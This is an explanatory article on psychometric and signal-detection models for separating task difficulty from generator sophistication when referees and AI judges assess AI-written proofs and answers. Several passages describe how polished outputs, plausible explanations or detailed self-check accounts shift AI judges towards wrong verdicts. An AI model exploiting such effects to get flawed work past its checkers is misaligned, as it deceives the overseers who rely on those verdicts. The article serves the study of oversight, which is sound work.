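# Psychometric designs for separating item difficulty from output sophistication

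## Two causes of judging errors that ordinary studies mix

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities and qualities with tests and ratings. One of its old problems is that an exam mark depends not only on the candidate but also on how hard the question was and who marked the paper, so a fair comparison of candidates has to separate these influences. A similar problem arises when people or other AI systems decide whether to accept proofs, programs and research papers written by AI. The checkers make more mistakes in some conditions than in others, and two explanations are usually offered. The task may be harder, so that the checker understands the subject less well, or the system that wrote the answer may be more capable, so that its remaining errors are subtler.

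If judging errors come from task difficulty, people can keep trusting verdicts on easy tasks, whichever system wrote the answers. But those verdicts will get worse with each stronger model if the errors come from the system's capability, even when the checkers understand the task. Ordinary studies rarely separate the two causes, because hard tasks tend to go to strong systems, so difficulty and capability rise together.

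### Proofs by a weak and a strong system

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten research problems with unpublished solutions to four AI systems and had about 30 expert mathematicians referee the 39 proofs that came back. The referees did not know which system had written which proof. Problem 1, from computability theory, asks whether a structure with certain properties exists. One does. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved it, and the referees asked only for minor revisions, chiefly to supply missing citations. Momus, a program from Princeton that calls Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, set out to prove that no such structure exists, and both referees rejected the attempt. Problem 2, from geometry, went the same way: ChatGPT's proof passed and Momus's did not. (Software faults spoiled part of the Momus run, so its results may understate what the system can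 do.)

Each problem here is a *task*, which psychometricians call an item. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus are *generators*, and each proof is an *output*, one generator's answer to one task. Each referee is a *judge*, the person or AI system that decides whether an output is correct. A study of judging also needs *ground truth*, the correct verdict on an output, known independently of the judges under study. The referees' verdicts are the only record here of which proofs are correct, so nobody can use them to count the referees' own mistakes.

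### Two rates in place of one accuracy score

A judge can reject sound work or pass flawed work, and each kind of error needs its own rate. The *correct-acceptance rate* is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. The *error-detection rate* is the share of incorrect outputs that the judge rejects. When researchers have inserted known mistakes into sound work, it is instead the share of those mistakes that the judge finds. Medical statisticians call the two rates sensitivity and specificity, respectively, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same names for large language models that grade other models' answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Machine learning papers often call them the true positive rate and true negative rate.

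Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a weighted average of the two. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, give the formula for medicine. For judging it becomes

accuracy = *c* × (correct-acceptance rate) + (1 − *c*) × (error-detection rate),

where *c* is the share of outputs that are correct. The weights are a property of the pile of outputs and not of the judge. One of the examples that Grunau and Linn work through is an exercise ECG that detects coronary disease in about 60% of the patients who have it and clears about 91% of those who do not. Its overall accuracy is 89% in a group where 5% of patients have the disease and 63% in a group where 90% do, though the test is the same in both.

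AI judges provide starker examples. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to olympiad problems, then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. They report two summary scores for each model. The scores for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the incorrect ones. Since 58% of the steps were correct, its overall accuracy was 63%. With the same two rates, its accuracy would be 90% on a set with 90% correct steps, though it would still miss six in seven errors. Harder tasks and weaker generators both raise the share of wrong outputs, so either can change a judge's accuracy even when the judge's behaviour stays the same.

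### Hard to solve and hard to judge

Task difficulty is how likely a defined group of solvers is to fail a task. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures it by having 15 models attempt each problem 64 times and averaging their pass rates. The definition has to name the solvers because difficulty depends on who they are. Richard Schwartz, who contributed Problem 2 to Abouzaid and colleagues, expected a good graduate student who knew his proof of a related conjecture to solve the problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know the proof might work on it for years.

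How hard an output is to judge is a separate matter that depends on both the output and the task. For example, two systems gave similar, correct proofs for Problem 1, but the referees praised the exposition of one and found the other so pedantic in places that they had trouble following it.

Many people expect checking to be easier than solving, and for some tasks it is. For example, multiplying the prime factors of a large number together is far easier than finding them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this expectation to psychology, where recognising an item is easier than recalling it, and to the P-versus-NP question in computer science. It also cites work that found no such gap on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models were better at generating than verifying.

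Pandit and colleagues compared writing and grading directly by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly, which they take as grounds for some optimism. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps it wrote correctly, so its grading score equals its writing score even though it has caught no errors. To score higher at grading, it only has to reject slightly more incorrect steps than correct ones.

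The difficulty of solving a problem can still cause judging errors. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. In 39.1% of the cases where judges wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. Researchers can test how many judging errors arise this way only if they measure difficulty by solvers' performance rather than by judges' errors.

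### Three meanings of sophistication

When "sophisticated" describes the generator, it means ability, which a researcher can measure as the share of tasks in some set that the generator solves.

It can also describe features of the output, such as its length, polish, internal consistency and number of obvious slips. In human writing, such features used to give some indication of correctness. The mathematician Terence Tao, in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, recalls that terrible mathematicians were also terrible writers of mathematics, and adds, "But AI has broken that signal." The referees for Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly found a related feature, proofs that treat routine parts in meticulous detail and pass over the hardest step with an appeal to "standard arguments". Features like these can be measured before anyone gives a verdict. The organisers of that exercise did roughly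 this when they assigned two or three referees to each proof according to how intricate it looked.

Other feature measures are harder to separate from judging. Zhou and colleagues used a separate language model to flag solutions with surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer of them in the work of more capable generators. That fits the idea that strong systems make mistakes that are harder to see. But the flags depend on a model noticing errors, which is what the study was trying to explain.

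In its last sense, "sophistication" means that an output's errors are hard to catch, which is the outcome being studied. If outputs are called sophisticated because judges missed their errors, no data could contradict the claim that judges miss more errors in sophisticated outputs. The claim can be tested only if output sophistication means the generator's ability or the features of its output, measured without regard to whether judges were fooled.

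Stronger generators do not always make errors that are harder to catch. In the data of Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote the most error-free solutions. Yet when the two strongest of the three generators, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges, both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, with only 4 flawless solutions out of 72, made the errors that were easiest to catch. The weakest generator therefore fits the hypothesis, but the order of the other two does not. Ranking the generators by how often they fooled judges would have hidden this mismatch.

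### Four cells, of which the usual study fills two

An invented example shows how the two causes get mixed. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), because effects on that scale can be added. Suppose a judge's log-odds of catching an error are 2 when a weak generator answers an easy task, and fall by 1 if the task is hard and by 1 if the generator is strong. The judge then catches 88% of errors when the task is easy and the generator is weak (log-odds 2), 73% when only the task is hard or only the generator is strong (log-odds 1), and 50% when the task is hard and the generator is strong (log-odds 0).

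Now a researcher gives the easy tasks to the weak generator and the hard tasks to the strong one. Only two of the four cells contain data, at 88% and 50%, a drop of 2 in log-odds. Let *a* be the part of the drop due to difficulty and *b* the part due to the generator. The data establish only that *a* + *b* = 2.

| Explanation | Weak, easy (observed) | Weak, hard | Strong, easy | Strong, hard (observed) |
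|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effects, the truth in this example (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 88% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Difficulty only (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) | 88% | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| Sophistication only (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong generator easier to judge (*a* = 3, *b* = −1) | 88% | 27% | 95% | 50% |

All four explanations fit the observed cells perfectly, including the last, in which a strong generator's errors are *easier* to catch. They differ only in their predictions for unobserved cells. Ten times as many judges would make the estimates of 88% and 50% more precise but would not constrain *a* and *b* any further. In statistical terms, the two causes are confounded in such a study and their separate effects are not identified. A formal model of judge, task and generator makes this exact.

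Suppose the researcher adds a third cell by giving hard tasks to the weak generator, and finds 73%. Then *a* is 1, and *b* must also be 1 if a strong generator hurts the judge's performance as much on easy tasks as on hard ones. Testing that assumption requires the fourth cell, in which the strong generator gets easy tasks.

Published benchmarks for judges of mathematics come close to the two-cell study. Pandit and colleagues list four earlier benchmarks that pair easy questions with weak generators. ProcessBench, the best-known earlier benchmark, has questions from easy to hard and generators from weak to medium. Their own benchmark, Hard2Verify, has hard questions and strong generators. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score reasoning steps, falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify at finding the first error. The score combines both rates, so the fall does not even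 measure error detection alone.

The two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty and generator strength. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which compares them, notes that Hard2Verify also has newer problems and longer solutions. Solution length rises with difficulty even within ProcessBench, where solutions to olympiad problems are roughly 50% longer than solutions to ordinary competition problems. Hard2Verify also has far more open-ended questions (78.5% against 10.3%), and its annotators mark a step wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. The benchmark is the demanding test its makers wanted, but no analysis of those two scores can divide the 41-point gap among the causes.

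### What a separating design must supply

A design that separates the causes has to vary each while holding the other fixed. Abouzaid and colleagues vary the generator while holding difficulty fixed by giving all four systems the same ten problems. Their design handles difficulty less well, because the models that the organisers used in preliminary tests solved none of the ten, so those models' pass rates can't distinguish harder problems from easier ones. The contributors' accounts, registered before the testing, suggest a much wider range of difficulty. The counterexample that settles Problem 7 took a few hours to find, while Problem 6 took two mathematicians four or five months.

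Researchers also need to measure both causes without using the judges under study. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If a researcher used that judge to measure ability, a generator that is right 20% of the time would appear to be right 42% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time would appear to be right 87% of the time, so a true gap of 75 points would shrink to 45. If strong generators do make errors that are harder to catch, the judge will overrate them as a result, and the ability measure will already include the judging errors it is meant to explain.

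Counting the errors that judges miss also requires a ground truth that doesn't depend on agreement among the judges. Suppose three referees accept a proof because its gap is too deep for any of them to find. A researcher who treats their unanimous verdict as the truth will record no error, exactly where an effect of sophistication would be largest.

Zhou and colleagues rely on known final answers, an independent standard that takes little effort to apply. The standard is imperfect because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a judge who rejects it for that reason is counted as mistaken. Proof-checking software avoids this problem when somebody has written the proof in a formal language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found in November 2026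 with the company's Claude model. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language with a small core program, the kernel, that checks the logic. No human or AI judge has to follow the argument to establish that it is correct.

Expert reports can serve as ground truth when the judges under study are not the experts themselves. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the First Proof referee reports to test AI judges on 16 proofs, 13 of which are flawed, with 24 errors in total. The three correct proofs are very few for estimating how often a judge accepts correct proofs, because a judge that reads each one once can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The test set also leaves out one of the four systems because each of its proofs contained so many errors. This is sensible for a benchmark of error-finding, but it removes a contrast between generators that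 would be useful for separating item difficulty from output sophistication.

Some judging tasks have no single right verdict. Whether a comment is toxic or an answer helpful can depend on how a rater reads the instructions, and the same rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual practice of making raters pick one option with letting them mark every option they consider reasonable, across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. On toxicity, the model that agreed best with the fuller ratings came second to last under forced choice, and it outperformed the forced-choice winner, which did 30% worse. On such tasks, a judge may have a low error-detection rate only because its verdicts differ from the human labels where both are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues suggest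 letting raters record the ambiguity, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Researchers can then exclude those outputs when counting missed errors.

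## A statistical model of judge, task and generator

The four-cell example took for granted that a hard task and a strong generator each subtract a fixed amount from a judge's log-odds of catching an error. This way of adding up effects comes from the statistics of exams. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that gives every person an ability and every item a difficulty. In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the psychometrician John Michael Linacre writes it as

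log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty.

Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, compare the person to a hurdler and the items to hurdles of different heights. A hurdler whose ability equals the height of the hurdle clears it half the time. The chance rises to 73% with one more unit of ability and 88% with two.

In this model, the difference between two people's log-odds of answering correctly is the same on every item. If Ann is one unit more able than Ben, her log-odds are one higher than his on easy and hard items alike. An examiner can therefore compare them even if they took different tests, as long as all the item difficulties are on one scale.

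The two-parameter model, which Wilson and De Boeck credit to Birnbaum, gives up this property to fit the data more closely. It adds a discrimination for each item:

log-odds of a correct answer = discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

A person one unit above an item's difficulty now succeeds 62% of the time if the item's discrimination is 0.5, and 88% of the time if it is 2. Ann's lead over Ben is half a unit on the first item and two units on the second, so its size depends on which questions the examiner chose.

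Both models also assume that a single ability governs all the answers, that more ability always means a better chance of a correct answer, and that answers to different items are independent once ability is known. *Neural Network Copulas for Generating Synthetic Test Data Preserving Psychometric Properties* lists these assumptions for the two-parameter case. The independence assumption can easily fail when the task is judging. A referee who misreads a definition on the first page of a proof may miss five errors for that one reason, and those five misses carry much less information than five independent ones.

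### Adding raters and measured properties

An essay's mark also depends on who marked it. Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, extended the Rasch model to cover this. For a pass-or-fail mark the extended model is

log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty − severity.

When a candidate with ability 2 attempts a task with difficulty 0.5, a lenient marker with severity −0.5 passes them 88% of the time, and a harsh one with severity 1 passes them only 62% of the time. Psychometricians call each source of variation a facet, so a model that includes candidates, tasks and markers is a many-facet model. It treats markers as independent experts with their own standards. Most of its early users were in medicine, where examiners do behave this way, according to Winsteps.

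Facet terms describe differences without explaining them, so an analysis might give one task a difficulty of 1.4 and another 0.2 without showing why they differ. In *Explanatory Response Models*, De Boeck and Wilson (2018) instead treat the responses as the outcome of a regression, with properties of the persons, items or person-item pairs as predictors.

*The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* (De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a questionnaire on verbal aggression, in which 316 people answered 24 items. Each item combines a frustrating situation with a reaction (cursing, scolding or shouting) and asks whether the respondent would want to react that way or would actually do it. A few effects can replace the 24 separate item terms. The log-odds of agreeing are 0.71 lower for items about doing than for items about wanting, and 1.06 lower when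 the respondent is to blame for the situation.

The model also gives each item a random residual. Without it, the model would assume that the listed properties explain the items completely, and De Boeck and colleagues note that this assumption almost always fails when tested against data. Here the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.21 among the "want" items and 0.46 among the "do" items, so the properties explain the "want" items better.

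### The judging model

The same pieces give a model of judging. For an incorrect output,

log-odds that the judge rejects it = *J* − *T* − *G* − *I*.

*J* is the judge's skill at catching errors. *T* is how much the task lowers the odds regardless of generator, and *G* is how much the generator lowers them regardless of task. *I* is the task-by-generator interaction, the extra amount for this pairing. In the four-cell example, *J* was 2, *T* was 1 for a hard task, *G* was 1 for a strong generator, and *I* was 0 in all four cells.

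*T* comes from the judges' verdicts, so it measures how hard a task makes judging and not how often solvers fail. Difficulty and sophistication, each measured without the judges, enter the model as predictors of its terms:

*T* = *a* × difficulty + leftover

*G* = *b* × sophistication + leftover

*I* = *m* × difficulty × sophistication + leftover

Here *a* and *b* are the two effects that the usual study mixes, and *m* measures whether they reinforce each other. The residual terms matter as much as they did for verbal aggression, because errors in a geometry problem may be harder to spot than its failure rate suggests, and a generator may tend to bury its weakest step in a long paragraph.

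Sophistication can mean the generator's ability, which has one value for all of that generator's outputs, or a feature such as length or polish, which varies between outputs. A researcher can study the effect of such a feature within a single generator's outputs.

### Telling worse from accepting more

A judge who rejects everything catches every error, so a model of incorrect outputs alone can't show how good a judge is. Signal detection theory deals with this by treating a judge's ability to distinguish between correct and incorrect outputs as separate from their general willingness to accept outputs.

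The theory assumes that each output gives the judge an impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs seem sounder on average than incorrect ones, but impressions of both kinds vary, so their bell curves overlap. The judge accepts any output that seems sounder than some threshold. Psychologists have described people's verdicts on syllogisms in this way. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes more lenient reasoners as those who place the threshold lower on a scale of argument strength.

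Two numbers summarise such a judge. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread, is *d′* ("d-prime"). Its usual name is sensitivity, but it is not the sensitivity of medical statistics. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is the criterion, and a negative criterion means a lenient judge. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas, which for judging become

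*d′* = z(correct-acceptance rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(correct-acceptance rate) + z(false-acceptance rate)].

The false-acceptance rate is one minus the error-detection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a weak generator's correct outputs and 30% of its incorrect ones. For a strong generator the figures are 97% and 55%.

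| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 90% (z = 1.282) | 97% (z = 1.881) |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 30% (z = −0.524) | 55% (z = 0.126) |
| *d′* | 1.81 | 1.76 |
| Criterion | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| Accuracy if 90% of outputs are correct | 88% | 92% |

False acceptances nearly double, but *d′* hardly changes. The judge distinguishes good work from bad almost as well as before, but accepts outputs more readily. Overall accuracy rises if most outputs are correct.

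Rearranging the two formulas gives z(error-detection rate) = criterion + ½*d′*, which shows how much each change contributes. In the example, z(error-detection rate) falls by 0.65, of which 0.62 comes from the change in criterion and 0.03 from the change in *d′*.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can discriminate equally well but have very different criteria, and so need different remedies. A lenient judge can be made stricter, for instance by requiring a higher score for acceptance. If *d′* has fallen, making the judge stricter can only reduce missed errors by also rejecting more correct work.

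Features of an output can shift the criterion in this way. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges whether given answers to questions about images were correct, and varied only the explanation that came with each answer. With an ordinary explanation, the judges rejected wrong answers less often, by about 13 percentage points, and correct answers less often, by about 11. The criterion moved towards acceptance by about 0.4 on average, with no clear change in mean *d′*. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so looking only at accuracy would have missed most of the damage. Task difficulty can't explain the shift, because the questions and answers were identical. Extra text alone can't explain it either, because explanations taken from other questions pushed the judges strongly towards rejection.

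Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction. Five AI judges checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. With each recommendation, they saw an account of the checks that the recommending system had supposedly made. As the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible judge rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The judges caught nearly every error at every level of detail. But they always saw a review that exposed the error, so the experiment could hardly have shown a loss of *d′* from well-hidden mistakes. Given the results of both experiments, a researcher can't assume that polish will make a judge more lenient, or less.

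To put both quantities into the judging model, let *t* be +½ for a correct output and −½ for an incorrect one. Then

z(chance of acceptance) = *t* × *d′* − criterion,

and *d′* and the criterion each get their own terms for judge, task, generator and interaction. A change in the criterion moves the acceptance of correct and incorrect outputs in the same direction, while a change in *d′* moves them apart. Estimating both effects of a generator therefore takes correct and incorrect outputs from it, at each level of difficulty. A study that shows judges only flawed work can measure how many errors they catch, but not whether a drop comes from poorer discrimination or greater leniency.

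The exam model most similar to this one is DeCarlo's (2019), from *An Item Response Model for True–False Exams Based on Signal Detection Theory*. In that model, an examinee compares the plausibility of a true-or-false statement with a threshold, much as a judge does with a proof.

The formulas for *d′* and the criterion assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and a researcher can't test that with one pair of acceptance rates. In the example above, if impressions of correct outputs varied slightly more than impressions of incorrect ones (by less than a tenth), a single pair of curves would produce all four percentages. Only the threshold would have moved, and the small fall in *d′* would be an artefact. Confidence ratings let the researcher estimate the widths, because each level of confidence acts as a further threshold.

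### When two columns are the same

A regression works from a table with one row for each verdict and one column for each effect. Statisticians call this table the design matrix. For the four cells it looks like this:

| Cell | Constant | Hard task | Strong generator | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, easy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, hard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong, easy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
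| Strong, hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The usual two-cell study has only the top and bottom rows, where the last three columns are identical, so adding 5 to *a* and subtracting 5 from *b* changes no prediction. De Boeck and colleagues state the general requirement that the matrix have full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

Adding the second row sets the difficulty column apart, but the generator and interaction columns still match until the third row separates them.

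In real studies, the columns are more often nearly identical, so the effects are identified in principle but estimated poorly. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between difficulty and generator strength makes the variance of each estimated effect about five times what it would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it about fifty times as large.

The same problem can affect claims about "strong" generators. In a study with two generators, everything that distinguishes them shares a column in the model, including ability, answer length, house style and the company that trained them. The study can show that judges miss more errors from one generator than from the other, but it can't attribute the difference to ability. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* describes a similar problem in exams. If a model has one term for a student called John and another for being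 male, the software can't divide John's performance between them. The residual terms in the explanatory model avoid the problem only because the model treats them as random draws that average zero, and two generators provide far too few draws for that to help.

### Linking tasks, generators and judges

Linacre's *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (2013) shows how the problem can arise in a model with a separate term for every person and item. Persons A and B answer items 1 and 2, while persons C and D answer items 3 and 4. Each person gets one item right. All four look equally able, but if items 3 and 4 are harder, C and D are more able than A and B, and the data can't rule that out.

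A benchmark builder can easily make the same mistake. Suppose generators A and B answer ten school-level problems, and generators C and D answer ten research problems. The verdicts are enough to compare A with B and C with D, but not A with C, because adding any amount to *T* for every research problem and subtracting the same amount from *G* for C and D leaves every prediction unchanged.

Using the same judges throughout doesn't separate task difficulty from people's ability when each group does a different task. Winsteps describes a data set in which the judges and all the scoring criteria overlap, but one group did only Task X and another did only Task Y. The Task X group got lower ratings. Either those people were less able or Task X was harder, and we can't tell which even though the groups shared judges.

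Software may still print a complete set of estimates with normal-looking standard errors and fit statistics, even though infinitely many other solutions fit equally well. Linacre's program Facets checks for disconnected blocks and reports them, but a general regression package may silently drop a column or return an answer that depends on its default assumptions.

Once the data are collected, the researcher can link the blocks only by making an assumption. One option is to assume that the two sets of tasks are equally difficult, which attributes the whole difference between the blocks to the generators. If the generators were assigned to tasks at random, the researcher can instead assume that the two groups of generators are equal on average. Neither assumption is plausible for a benchmark that deliberately gives hard problems to strong systems.

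When two generators answer tasks in separate difficulty ranges, measuring difficulty on a common scale can isolate the generator's effect only by extrapolation. Suppose the weak generator answers problems with failure rates from 10% to 40%, and the strong one answers problems with failure rates from 60% to 90%. The researcher can fit a line within each range showing how judging errors rise with difficulty, extend both lines into the gap, and take the difference between them as the generator's effect. This estimate depends on the lines staying straight between 40% and 60%, where there are no data.

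It is better to collect responses that link the two sets of tasks. If C and D also answer some of the school-level problems, or A and B attempt some of the research problems, all four generators and both sets of tasks share a scale.

Judges also need to be linked when each output gets only one verdict. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all raters score one common set in that case. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found in simulations that shrinking the common set destabilizes rater estimates more than examinee or task estimates.

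Even a linked design can fail to measure distances if the results are too orderly. In an Olympic figure skating example that Linacre found, the five best performances received only ratings of 58 and 59 (out of 60), and no judge gave any of the other 75 more than 58. The data show that the top five were better, but not by how much, because a Rasch model measures distance by how often the expected order is reversed. Similarly, the estimated gap between two generators would be infinite if judges caught every error from one and none from the other, and so would the estimated difficulty of a task that nobody solved.

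### Fixing the zero point

Even a fully linked design does not determine the origin of the scale. Adding 10 to every judge's *J* and every task's *T* changes no prediction, and neither does adding 10 to every *J* and every generator's *G*. The researcher therefore sets the origin by convention, for example by making the average *T* and the average *G* zero. If the model has a free *I* for every pairing of task and generator, the *I* values must also average zero for each task and for each generator. Otherwise, part of a task's general effect could be counted in its interactions.

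The choice of origin does not affect differences between tasks or between generators within one study, but it matters when comparing two studies. If each study sets its own average task to zero, a generator with *G* = 0.5 in both may have been much harder to judge in one than in the other.

Anchor tasks put the estimates from two studies on the same scale. The second study reuses some tasks from the first, fixes their *T* values at the earlier estimates, and estimates all the other values relative to them. This assumes that the anchors' difficulty has not changed, which is risky with AI judges because a newer model may have been trained on the tasks and their solutions.

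### Interaction, noise and the choice of scale

The interaction is the hardest term to estimate. Suppose every generator answers every task once and a single judge gives one verdict on each answer. A model with a free *I* for every pair of generator and task can reproduce every verdict exactly, including lucky guesses, which leaves no variation for estimating noise.

Adding judges improves the evidence about a particular output, but it doesn't show how much a generator's outputs vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose ten judges read the one proof that a strong generator wrote for a hard problem, and three of them catch its error. That is fair evidence about this proof, but on another attempt the same generator might have made a different mistake that nine of the ten would have caught. With only one output for each pairing of task and generator, the quirks of that output are completely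 confounded with the interaction between task and generator. To separate them, each generator has to answer the same task several times.

Running an AI judge repeatedly on the same output adds less information than the same number of independent verdicts would. Chen and colleagues ran every judge three times on each case, but they treated the runs as repeated measurements and based their uncertainty estimates on the 19 tasks.

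Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. In the four-cell example, switching to the strong generator lowers the share of errors the judge catches by 15 percentage points on easy tasks (from 88% to 73%) and by 23 on hard ones (from 73% to 50%). Someone working in percentages would report that sophistication does more harm when the task is hard. In log-odds the drop is exactly 1 both times, so there is no interaction. If the judge instead caught 58% of the strong generator's errors on hard tasks, there would be no interaction in percentages, but in log-odds the strong generator would do less harm on hard tasks than on easy ones.

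The choice between log-odds and the z scale of signal detection matters much less. De Boeck and colleagues note that multiplying by 1.7 roughly converts z values to log-odds. On the z scale, the two falls in the example are 0.56 and 0.62, a difference that could be detected in few studies.

The choice between percentages and log-odds depends on the purpose. An editor who wants to know how many flawed papers will get through needs percentages. Log-odds are usually better for testing whether two causes work independently, because a percentage near 0% or 100% has little room to change, so a cause can't shift it as much as it would near 50%. Some interactions remain on any scale. If a strong generator's errors were harder to catch than a weak one's on hard tasks but easier to catch on easy tasks, no order-preserving change of scale could make the effects of generator strength and task difficulty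 additive.

### What the Rasch assumptions buy, and how misfit shows

With no interactions and equal discrimination, a researcher can estimate the terms of a Rasch-family model from raw totals alone. Given which outputs a judge saw, the estimate of that judge's *J* depends only on how many errors the judge caught, not on which ones. Judges don't all have to read every output, because a few linked verdicts are enough to predict the missing ones.

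Those predictions depend on the model's assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) points out that the standard many-facet model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and all items discriminate equally, which may not hold in practice. Suppose one judge's log-odds of catching an error fall by 2 between easy and hard tasks and another's fall by 1. If the first judge marks the strong generator's work and the second marks the weak generator's, the difference between the judges will look like a task-by-generator interaction.

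Mignemi and colleagues relax these assumptions by giving items and raters separate discriminations and adding terms for particular pairs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives each wording of an AI judge's prompt its own discrimination. One of Mignemi and colleagues' pair terms covers a rater who is unusually harsh or lenient towards one subject. The model of judge, task and generator probably needs an equivalent judge-by-generator term, because an AI judge may grade its own model's work more leniently than other models' work.

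Misfit shows in the residuals, the differences between what happened and what the model predicted. If the model gives a judge an 88% chance of catching an error and the judge misses it, the residual is 2.7 times the standard deviation of such a verdict. One such miss is not unusual, since 12% of these verdicts should be misses. If the model fits, residuals standardised this way should average about 0 over many verdicts and have a standard deviation of about 1. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) checked this for AI judges of summaries.

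A model can fit well overall and still miss a large interaction. Suppose the judge in the four-cell example catches only 30% of errors when a strong generator answers a hard task, where additive effects would give 50%. If a researcher fits a model without an interaction to equal numbers of verdicts from the four cells, its predictions are off by only about 3 points in each cell, because the model spreads the discrepancy across all four. Including the interaction from the start is safer than adding it only if the residuals look large.

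How to handle misfit is partly a philosophical choice. Wilson and De Boeck contrast a prescriptive tradition, which keeps the Rasch model because of its measurement properties, with an empirical one, which changes the model to suit the data. In the prescriptive tradition, according to Winsteps, observations that don't fit distort the picture of what the test measures, though they may reveal something else, such as a wrong answer key. An examiner can often drop a badly fitting question with little loss, but a researcher who did that in a study of judges might discard the tasks on which strong generators' errors are hardest to catch.

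## Measuring task difficulty with expert validation, pass rates and fitted scales

The judging model requires a difficulty value for every task, from a source other than the judges' verdicts. Researchers usually give the task to a defined group of solvers and count the failures. They can also time the solvers, or ask a person or a language model to estimate the task's difficulty. These scales often disagree, and some rate a faulty question as very hard.

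### Expert validation in GPQA

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to be hard even for people with a search engine. An expert writes each question and estimates its level, from undergraduate to postgraduate. An expert validator in the same field then tries to answer it, and the writer may revise it before another validator tries. Three skilled non-experts with web access also attempt it.

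Over all the questions collected, the expert validators gave the writer's answer 65% of the time. GPQA reports that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator admitted or described a mistake in their comments. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The non-experts got 34% right, though they spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers.

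Developers mostly test their models on the Diamond subset of 198 questions. To qualify, a question must have been answered correctly by both validators, or by one if the other made a clear mistake. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard page, states a second requirement, that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

Later descriptions often get these details wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) omits the exception for a validator's slip. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond, but the 65% is for the whole collection, and Diamond's selection rule makes a non-expert score above 33% impossible.

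### Three attempts and a narrow range

Three attempts give a very imprecise estimate of a single question's difficulty. If a third of all suitable non-experts could answer it, the share correct among three of them would have a standard error of 27 percentage points. All three would get it wrong 30% of the time, and at least two would get it right 26% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 89 people. At 20 minutes per attempt, the figure GPQA uses in a rough cost estimate, that is about 30 hours of work per question.

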